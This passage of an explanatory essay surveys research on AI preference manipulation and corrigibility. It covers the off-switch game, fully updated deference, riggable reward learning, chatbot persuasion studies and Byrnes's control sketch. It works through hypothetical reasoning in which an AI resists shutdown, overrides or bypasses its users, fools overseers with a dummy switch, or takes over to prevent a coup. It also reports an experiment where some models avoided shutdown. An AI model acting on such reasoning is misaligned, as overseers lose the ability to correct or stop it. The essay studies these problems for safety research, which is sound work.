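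In their main example, a system can show a viewer conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, he scores each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. After one step with them, he scores each further step with them at 100. Suppose the system chooses the option with the higher total, using the scores he gives at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. So the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

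Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Notion | Preferences that judge each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | It can reward converting the viewer |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | It ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | It can lock them in, or make the person miserable |
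| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at that step without the AI | It can't count improvements due to the AI, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | It can reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
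| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All sets the person could come to hold must find the AI at least as good as inaction | It often permits only inaction |

The failure of initial reward is the least obvious. A system that ignores all later preferences can still have reason to influence them. If the viewer already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy content, and would win him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and living as a poet then changes his preferences. He hates it and scores every further step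 at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't remove the problem. Converting the viewer is worthwhile only over three or more steps, so a shorter horizon prevents it. But a system that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, which a more far-sighted system would avoid because it wins a click today but loses the user's trust later.

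Carroll and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, existing methods resemble some of these notions. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward because an answer that flatters or misleads the rater can win.

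Treating θ as one more feature of the state, like the promise to feed the cat, doesn't avoid the choice among the eight notions. A single reward function could then depend on both the situation and the person's current preferences, but it would evaluate each step by those current preferences. This amounts to real-time reward, the notion that led to the viewer's conversion. Carroll and colleagues also prove that any of their notions becomes an ordinary problem with one fixed reward if the state records the whole history. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen the utility of each history. For Nina, a designer could define *U*(nudged) as 2 or as 9, and either would be a valid history utility.

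The mathematics can't settle that choice, because it doesn't distinguish a bad influence from a good one. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Her problem has the same numbers and transitions as the viewer's. Many people would still let the trainer nudge Diana and forbid the system to convert the viewer, so they must be relying on something the model leaves out.

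### Steering the learning process

So far the machine has had correct information about what people want at each moment. A machine that is still learning this can also go wrong by influencing what it learns, even if nobody's preferences change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who wants career advice and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks first. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child only maximises the reward it ends up with, it will ask the mother.

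The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses it 1 point whichever career is right. Asking her still yields 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. By either the banker's or the doctor's standard alone, the child is certain to lose a point by asking her, but it accepts this loss so that it can be judged by the more generous standard.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. They simulated an agent learning to move around a small grid, where it could ask either parent about a career, collect money or collect a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent learned never to ask. Without an answer, it treated both careers as equally likely, so it expected ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points from going straight for the money.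 Under the reward function it would have learned by asking, it earned −0.1 points.

An agent may still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is ½ either way, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will reverse the rule. To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues want learning to be *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent can only discover them.

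Their general method for this uses a counterfactual. If we tell a machine to maximise whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. If we tell it to maximise the function that someone would have written had we never turned the machine on, it gains nothing by writing its own. In Nina's case, the app would serve the tastes she would have had without it. The method therefore has the same drawback as natural shifts reward, because her new love of opera could never count in the app's favour. The designers must also work out a great deal in advance, since Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable.

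### What chatbots have changed so far

In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), conversations with chatbots changed what people said they would choose. The researchers asked people whether they would rather tell a chatbot or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared both among people who had at first wanted a human and among those who had wanted AI.

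Shi and colleagues call these choices path-dependent, meaning that earlier experience affects later choices. But much of the effect may be learning. People who talked to the chatbot found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. After using it, those who had wanted a human rated its support as highly as the people who chose the chatbot had expected to rate it. Like the diner who gives up oysters, they may still want the same thing, a kind listener, but have new beliefs about where to find one.

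In another experiment, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The length of the experiment makes a passing mood a less likely explanation, though it also gave participants a month to learn what the chatbot was like. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over repeated sessions people felt closer to a model and told it more about themselves, which again needn't involve any new preference.

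*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) claims a deeper change. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. The average rating of the acts it defended fell from 7.49 to 7.10 after the discussion and was 6.97 two weeks later. The average for the acts it condemned rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later.

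The evidence is weak. The study was small, and the chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people give them a second time. Ratings of the acts discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed at about 5.4, but they had started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis rules out this drift towards the middle as the explanation. Even if they are right, some participants may simply have heard a good argument.

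So chatbots can probably shift what people choose, but it is much less certain that they have changed anyone's preferences without changing their beliefs. The difference matters for what designers should do, because few people would want to undo a change that came from learning something true, but they might if the chatbot had lied to them or made them dependent.

### Weighing Nina's selves against each other

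In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. He assigns a weight to each self's utilities and argues that the person should choose the option with the highest weighted average utility.

Let *w* be the weight of Nina's present self and 1 − *w* the weight of the self who loves opera. Leaving her alone scores 5 whatever the weights. Nudging her scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*, which exceeds 5 if *w* is below 4/7. With equal weights, nudging scores 5.5, so the app should nudge her. Pettigrew's method gives Nina one function again, and it explains why she might put up with some boredom for a taste she will be glad to have.

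This calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee that, because the zero and unit of each self's utility scale are arbitrary. We could rescale both selves' utilities so that each gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, without changing any preference. With equal weights, the two options would then tie at ½. To break the tie, we would need to know whether the later Nina's love of opera is stronger than the present Nina's boredom, and we can't learn that from either ranking.

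The method also doesn't stop an app from creating a self that is easy to please. Suppose the app could make Nina so fond of the jingle that she would score her year at 99, while her present self scores it at 2. Even if her present self has 96 per cent of the weight, the jingle scores 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 99 = 5.88, which is still more than 5. A designer could give no weight to selves that the app creates by manipulation, but would first have to define manipulation.

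Past selves raise a different problem. A man who promised himself at the age of ten that he would become a train driver is hardly obliged to become one. But someone who has spent twenty years writing a book may feel that she owes it to her younger self to finish it, even if the subject no longer excites her much. Any fixed weight on past preferences will seem too high in the first case or too low in the second.

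### Preferences about how to change

Nina may have views about how her tastes should develop. She might welcome a love of opera that grew from evenings with friends, but resent the same love if an app secretly produced it. Philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have studied such higher-order preferences. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wishes he didn't want one.

A utility function over histories that include Nina's changing preferences can represent these views. For instance, it could assign 8 to learning to love opera from friends, 5 to keeping her present tastes and 1 to the secret nudging. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions that evaluate changes from one set of preferences to another might help express what makes an influence legitimate, although their own model doesn't use such functions.

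This seems a better guide than either of Nina's rows in the table, because it uses her view of the thing in dispute. But her higher-order preferences can change as well. A convert to a strict sect may come to approve of the pressure that converted him, although he would have condemned it beforehand. A designer would again have to decide which of his views counts. The same question arises for his preferences about how his higher-order preferences should change. Paul's point about parenthood also applies here, because Nina can't easily rank the ways of becoming someone whose experience she can't yet imagine.

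### Standards for legitimate change

A designer could instead set standards for the process, without deciding which self is right. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the assumption that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. They propose instead that a system try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

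- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back at the end, should not much regret what happened.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far the system may move her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
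- *Empowerment under uncertainty* asks the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

These constraints let us distinguish between cases in which Nina's four numbers are the same. Suppose the app nudged her towards online betting instead of opera, with the same scores. The first constraint would count against the app if she came to bet money that she wanted to save for her children, and the fourth would count against it if it exaggerated her chances of winning.

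The constraint on influence is harder to get right. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline, add up these distances over time, and cap the total. A lasting change therefore counts again at every step. If the app permanently moved Nina's taste by 0.1 and measured it monthly, it would add 0.1 to the total each month, reaching 6 in five years, even if it did nothing after the first month. Over a long enough period, any fixed cap rules out every lasting change, including the ones she is glad of. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, meant to restrict how fast her preferences change, but as written it restricts how far they may be from the baseline at any one time, however gradually they got there.

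Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system, and admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For example, if a woman has learned not to want a university education, an assistant that encouraged her to apply would move her a long way from that baseline, and might be right to do so.

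Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a system can satisfy it by producing a person who endorses whatever happened. The other constraints are meant to prevent this but may not always succeed. A patient recruiter for the sect could bring the convert's wants, identity and values into perfect agreement without telling any factual lies. Whether he also stayed within the limits on influence would depend on the baseline and the allowance, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open. They regard these as normative choices that designers should make explicitly, and think the standards should be stricter for systems with more influence over people.

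## Deference by an AI that learns what people value

A designer who doesn't want to decide which of Nina's preferences count could build an AI that leaves the decision to her. The AI would try to serve her preferences without claiming to know them, so it would watch what she does and ask her when it was unsure. Some researchers argue that such an AI would also let people switch it off, because it would take the attempt as a sign that it had misunderstood them.

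An *assistance game* is a formal model of this arrangement. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff, the person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility depends on. The machine starts with probabilities for the things she might want and revises them as she acts. For example, if a household robot sees its owner pour away a cup of coffee with sugar, it makes the next one without sugar. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that plays assistance games with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the computer game Minecraft.

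### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of shutdown to one decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much its owner would value it. The robot can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

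Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action only if it is good for her.

The robot therefore waits for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good. If only lightning could trip the switch, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it working.

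The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot learns. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose *p* is at least ½. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p*, so waiting gains 10(1 − *p*). That is 4 when *p* is 0.6, but only 0.1 when *p* is 0.99. If the owner is asleep and waking her would lower her utility by more than 0.1, a robot that is 99 per cent sure will act without asking.

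People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. Suppose the robot's owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

10*p*(1 − ε) − 10(1 − *p*)ε = 10(*p* − ε),

which beats acting at once exactly when 1 − *p* > ε. In other words, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only while the action is more likely to be bad than its owner is to give the wrong answer. An owner who errs one time in twenty loses her say over every action that the robot is more than 95 per cent sure about.

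Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a similar case. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. But he might mishear her, or she might say no out of politeness. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking.

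Rob could listen to Alice and then decide for himself. At an error rate of 2 per cent he wouldn't mind hearing her answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. So wanting to learn what people think is different from deferring to them. Neth adds that Rob's behaviour now depends on the probabilities he starts with. Designers turned to assistance games because they couldn't write down the right values, and the right starting probabilities are presumably just as hard to write down.

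Even a person who never makes mistakes may lack information. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

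| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, and she benefits on average. Garber and colleagues show that telling the user more or the assistant less can make an assistant defer less often, although either change might be expected to make it defer more.

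### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's main objection to this approach is that the off-switch game leaves out an option the AI may have, which is to avoid being switched off, find out what people want, and then do it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents the objection as a choice among six policies.

Suppose an AI is developing an island. It believes that the islanders want a forest, a town or farmland, each with probability ⅓, and that they know which. When it starts planting trees, they run for the switch. The AI concludes that they don't want a forest, so a town and farmland now have probability ½ each. Let 1 be the score for the best island the AI could make if it knew what they wanted, and 0 the score for land put to the wrong use. For illustration, the policies might score as follows:

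| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep planting the forest | 0 |
| Build a town | 0.5 |
| Make farmland | 0.5 |
| Compromise, with half of each | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let the islanders develop the island | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out what they want, then do it | 0.95 |

The islanders score only 0.6 because they are less skilled than the AI, but they will build the right thing. If the AI had only the first five options, it would shut down. The case for shutdown would be even stronger if ten equally likely uses for the land remained, because a guess or an even compromise would then score only 0.1.

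The last policy still beats shutdown, because the AI's greater skill more than makes up for the 0.05 lost to the time spent learning. The AI can predict this, so it has a reason to protect itself from the switch while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede much of this in their conclusion, where they write that a robot that can learn about its owner's wishes in other ways may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

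Arbital argues that if the designers made the AI believe that it can't learn any more, they would also remove its reason to defer. The AI leaves the island to the islanders only if it believes that what they do reflects what they want, and in that case it can learn what they want by watching them. If nothing they did could settle what they want, the AI would aim for the best average over the remaining possibilities, and would have as much reason to resist as an AI with a fixed goal.

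So far the islanders are better off, since they end up with 0.95 instead of 0.6. But the AI could learn the wrong thing, and people want an off switch for such cases. Suppose it sees that the islanders treasure old photographs of the harbour and concludes that they want to live in a replica of the old port. It will then build the replica very efficiently, and nobody will be able to stop it.

### The price of being overridden

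The scores in the table compare finished islands, so they come from an end-state utility function. The islanders may also care about who decided. Suppose that being overridden lowers their utility by *c*, and that the AI counts this loss. Resisting shutdown is then worth 0.95 − *c* and deferring is still worth 0.6, so deferring is better only if *c* is greater than 0.35.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related point using the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner has told it to drop the thing, it would rather do so than disobey. Thorstad argues that an AI that cares about respecting human preferences similarly won't be indifferent between a history in which it obeys a request to shut down and one in which it defies it.

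In laboratory experiments, most principals gave up some money to keep control of a decision, so *c* is probably above zero for many people. It is less clear whether *c* reaches 0.35, which on this scale is more than a third of the difference between a ruined island and a perfect one. Someone who pays a little to run her own project may still be glad to leave an operation to the surgeon.

The AI may also be unsure about *c*. If it gives probability 0.3 to *c* = 1 and 0.7 to *c* = 0, the expected value of *c* is 0.3. Resisting is then worth 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, which is still more than 0.6, so the AI overrides the islanders. If they mind being overridden, they end up at −0.05, worse off than with a ruined island.

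The AI would do better to ask them first, if it could do so without resisting. It would then defer if *c* was 1 and override them if *c* was 0, for an expected score of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.845. But *c* is then one more fact for the AI to learn, and once it knows *c*, it stops deferring to anyone whose *c* is below 0.35.

Larger stakes can outweigh any fixed penalty for overriding people. If the same choice affected the same islanders for ten times as long, all the scores in the table would be ten times as large. Overriding them would then gain 3.5, so even a penalty of *c* = 1 would not protect them. The penalty might grow too, especially if the stakes were larger because more people lived on the island and each of them minded, but it need not grow as fast as the gain. A designer could instead give people's control priority over any amount of other benefit, which would violate the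 continuity axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which treats the shutdown problem as a special kind of assistance game, argues for utilities that allow such priorities.

It also matters what *c* measures. If *c* measures the islanders' distress, the AI can avoid it by deceiving them, for example by letting them press a dummy switch and carrying on out of sight. If *c* applies to the overriding itself, hiding the override does not reduce *c*, and the AI needs a history utility.

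Preferences that depend on history also make deference more fragile. The owner in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth to her, but Nina can judge a year of opera only by her present tastes. An AI that serves her later tastes would treat some of her refusals as mistakes. If three in ten of her answers conflicted with her later preferences, ε would be 0.3 in the calculation above, and the AI would stop asking her once it was 70 per cent sure. An AI that served her present tastes would have no such reason to overrule her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to people who can't compare some of their options, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind. This may describe Nina better, but someone still has to say what the AI should do when her utility functions conflict.

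### What a brain scan could teach

The AI that kills its overseer and disassembles the brain to learn what the overseer valued takes the last policy in the table to an extreme. Suppose its scan is perfect, so it knows everything the overseer knew. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI which observes everything the human observes never needs to wait for the human's decision, so this AI would calculate that it lost nothing by killing the overseer.

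But if people's histories form their values, a brain scan shows only their dispositions, meaning how they would respond to various events. Consider a young islander who would come to love farming if she spent the summer on her uncle's farm, and town life if she spent it with friends in the port. In spring she has both dispositions but doesn't yet prefer either life. A scan can't show how she will spend the summer, because that depends on her uncle, her friends and the weather. If the AI could predict all this, it would learn which values she would form. But if it can also influence where she spends the summer, it is partly choosing the values it claims to be discovering.

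This gives some kinds of AI a reason to leave her alive. If an AI aims to serve the values she will actually reach and can't predict them, it will learn more by letting her live through the summer than by taking her brain apart in spring. But this gives the AI no reason to leave its off switch working, since it could disable the switch first and still wait until autumn to learn what she values.

Even if a person's values never changed, the AI would have to distinguish them from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that a machine can already predict what a person would do in every situation. They model the person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Given a suitable planner, any reward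 function fits any behaviour. For example, if a man loses at chess every Sunday, he may want to win but choose his moves badly, or he may want to lose and choose them well.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Three of the simplest are absurd:

- He wants nothing, and simply behaves as he does.
- He wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and always succeeds.
- He wants to avoid exactly the moves he makes, and always fails.

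The second explanation would fit anyone, just as it fitted the twitching robot. Every explanation has to reproduce all his behaviour, but a sensible one must also specify which moves were mistakes, so it will probably be longer than these three. If we reverse both parts of the sensible explanation, so that he wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, the result is about as simple.

A wrong choice could have very bad results. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the man's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what counts as wanting and what counts as error, and that it can't learn these from observation alone.

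Their proof concerns behaviour, and a brain scan would reveal more. It might show that one of the cold-water students remembered the long trial as less painful than his own dial readings indicated, or that the chess player feels miserable when he loses. But this helps only if we already assume that a choice based on a false memory is a mistake, or that misery is a sign of not getting what one wants. Most people would accept both assumptions. They would agree less about whether Nina's boredom with opera reflects her values or a lack of experience.

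Asking people which of their choices were mistakes doesn't settle the matter either, because their answers also depend on what has happened to them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments on the Allais paradox in which some participants, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice was rational. In other experiments, people judged their own values differently when the questions came in a different order.

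### Replies to Yudkowsky

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with an AI that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns that they like red, it has no more reason to defer to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to devise the off-switch game, replied there that the failure is due to the AI's starting assumptions rather than to its uncertainty. It could be so sure of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. Some defenders of assistance games go further and argue that if the AI gives the right values some chance at the start and keeps learning, it will be right by the time it is sure enough to resist correction.

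Evidence doesn't always favour the right values, because it favours one explanation over another only if the two predict different things. Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.9 that the chess player wants to lose and plays well, and 0.1 that he wants to win and plays badly. If both explanations predict every move he will ever make, the probabilities will still be 0.9 and 0.1 after a thousand games. So the designers have to give the AI suitable assumptions about how people make mistakes, as well as including the truth among the possibilities it considers.

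Russell also argued that "keep observing" is an action that the AI would propose like any other. If observing is harmless, people have no reason to forbid it. If it might do harm, for instance because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so it will ask. Asking works as long as the AI trusts the answer. But the islanders are already showing that they object by running for the switch, and the AI resists because it thinks they would be better off if it ignored them.

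The deeper disagreement is about how much uncertainty achieves. Yudkowsky holds that an AI with a flawless rule for learning human values would do what people want, but still wouldn't let anyone correct it. If the rule had a flaw, nobody could fix it afterwards. On his view, uncertainty only means that the designers must get the rule right at the first attempt, instead of the values themselves. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody can do it in their head, but writing down a method and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves.

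The comparison favours Russell a little too much. We can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but we can check a set of values only against people's judgements, which change with their experiences. When values depend on a person's history, it isn't clear what a correct answer would be until somebody decides which history counts.

Russell also suggests that small errors would be tolerable, because an AI that gave people 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had would probably leave them much better off than they could manage alone. That is hard to dispute, but a seemingly small error in a utility function can cause a large loss. If the function was right about everything except that it left out forgotten pain, the AI might put Ruth through an hour of agony she would later forget in order to make her a penny richer.

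Uncertainty may still be useful for a limited time. An AI with a lot left to learn about people has good reason to ask them before it acts, and researchers could use that time to improve its learning rule. Thorstad defends this part of the lesson of assistance games. He argues that if people urgently ask an AI to stop, their request is evidence that carrying on risks a catastrophe, and many AIs would then prefer to shut down. We could expect otherwise, he argues, only if we assumed that the AI was badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. But an AI could also understand the request and conclude that the people making it were mistaken.

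This is harder to apply to present chatbots, because their developers don't build them as players of assistance games. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, all since superseded, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the figure fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions, and we can learn little from the experiment about an AI that understands a request to stop but thinks it misguided.

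Others think Yudkowsky's objection demands the impossible, because nobody can learn from the same correction forever. They say that once a rational AI has taken account of everything people could tell it, it will treat their next objection as one more piece of evidence, and may reasonably conclude that the people are confused. They add that a good reasoner should also notice when its model of the world is failing. Suppose the AI thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the islanders would be terrified of the town it built, and they are terrified. It is much more likely to have overlooked something about them than to have witnessed a one-in-a-billion event, so it should think of new explanations and start asking again.

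This is good advice for any reasoner, but it works only if the AI can think of explanations that weren't on its original list and finds the islanders' terror surprising. If it had predicted that they would panic for a week and then settle down happily, their panic would confirm its view. The demand is impossible only for an AI that defers solely to learn. People accept a referee's decision even when they are sure it is wrong, and they don't do it to learn from the referee. An AI that accepted correction in the same spirit would have to care about more than getting the answer right.

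## An AI that cares how things come about

Players who accept a referee's mistake want to win, but not by ignoring the referee. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes suggests building an AI with a similar mix of preferences. He argues that an AI that cares only about future states is a bad fit for corrigibility, because people who want to be able to switch it off care about what happens on the way to those states.

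Byrnes gives what he calls a stripped-down sketch of an AI that makes paperclips. The AI separately scores how well each plan fits two descriptions, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. We could turn the first description into a ranking of end states by counting paperclips. The second applies to the whole plan, just as "going to the football game" covers the journey and the crowd as well as the final score. Byrnes points out that people have no trouble judging whether a plan fits this kind of description.

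### Remaining in control and winding up in control

Byrnes contrasts his second description with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". Suppose the AI takes over in 2030, builds factories while nobody can object, and hands power back in 2090. If the AI cares only about who is in charge in 2100, this plan is as good as one in which people never lost control, and it yields more paperclips. But the plan fails for the sixty years the AI is in charge if the AI cares whether people remain in control.

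One commenter objected that remaining in control means being in control at every future moment, so wanting to remain in control is a preference about the future. A utility function that scores all those moments is a history utility, so to that extent the disagreement is about terminology.

But scoring every moment also has a problem. Suppose the AI gets a point for each year in which people are in control, and it predicts that a group of generals will seize power in five years and keep it for twenty. It could prevent the coup by taking over now and stepping down after six years, so that people would lose six years of control instead of twenty. An AI that maximises its points will therefore take over. Requiring that people be in control at every moment doesn't help, because they lose control for some years whether or not the AI takes over. To rule out the takeover, the score has to depend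 on who takes control away from people, so that the AI loses points for doing it but not for failing to stop somebody else.

### A concept without a formula

Byrnes at first thought that earlier researchers had looked for a corrigible utility function over future states. A commenter called ADifferentAnonymous pointed out that the shutdown-button model already assigns utilities to complete histories, as does the original paper on utility indifference, a method for making an AI indifferent to whether people press its off switch. Byrnes agreed and reworded his post. Using histories is therefore not new, and it had not been enough to solve the problem. His sketch adds the idea that the AI would learn what "remaining in control" means from books and videos, much as people learn concepts, instead of getting a definition from its designers.

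Another commenter found this too vague to assess. He argued that if the idea is coherent, someone should be able to invent a toy world that keeps the essentials and write down the utility function for it. Until someone does, he thought, critics have nothing definite to attack, and the author may not notice conflicts among the things he wants from the AI. He also thought the subject's history counted against Byrnes, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had tried harder and more concretely and had failed. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important [IABIED Resources]*, recalls that MIRI's attempt involved talking to people who had thought it wouldn't be hard to specify a corrigible mind in a toy environment.

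Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to put such concepts into mathematics, but human brains use them, so a machine could too. He added that he was rebutting an argument that this line of research must fail, which does not require a working plan. He compared this to refuting a claim that a certain strategy could never prove a famous conjecture, which can be done without proving the conjecture. That is a fair defence of a modest claim. MIRI's failure is also weaker evidence against him than it looks, since MIRI was trying to write definitions and he proposes to do without one. But without a definition, we cannot say what his AI would do when the concept is unclear.

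There would be many cases where it is unclear whether a concept applies. In the comments, Byrnes imagines that Sally, his rainforest campaigner, has a colleague called Ahmed who shares her aim. They might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving the forest, and one of them might then act in a way that the other strongly opposed. "Control" is no clearer. If a parliament follows an AI's advice in every vote because the advice has always been good, some people would say that the parliament is still in control and others that it lost control years ago. Byrnes suggests that the AI could notice when a plan stretches its concepts, and then deduct points or ask somebody. He says that this doesn't answer the question, which he considers important and open.

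### Trading control against results

The sketch also leaves open how to combine the two scores, and mentions a weighted average as one possibility. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A cautious plan asks permission at every stage and scores 1 for control and 0.5 for results. An ambitious plan skips some of the asking and scores 0.98 for control and 1 for results. If *w* is the weight on control, the cautious plan gets *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) and the ambitious one gets 0.98*w* + (1 − *w*). The cautious plan scores higher only if *w* is above 0.96. If the ambitious plan scored 0.999 for control instead, *w* would have to be above 0.998.

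So with any weight below 1, the AI will give up a little of people's control for a large enough gain, and it can do so repeatedly. If fifty ambitious plans each took 2 per cent of people's remaining control, people would be left with about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰) of the control they started with.

A designer could use a threshold instead. The AI would reject any plan that scored below 0.95 for control and choose the plan with the best results among the rest. The ambitious plan passes, and so do all fifty if the AI judges each one separately. The threshold works better if it applies to the total control people have left, since the third ambitious plan would bring that down to 0.94. But then the AI has to remember how much control its earlier plans took away, and it has no reason to preserve more control than the threshold requires.

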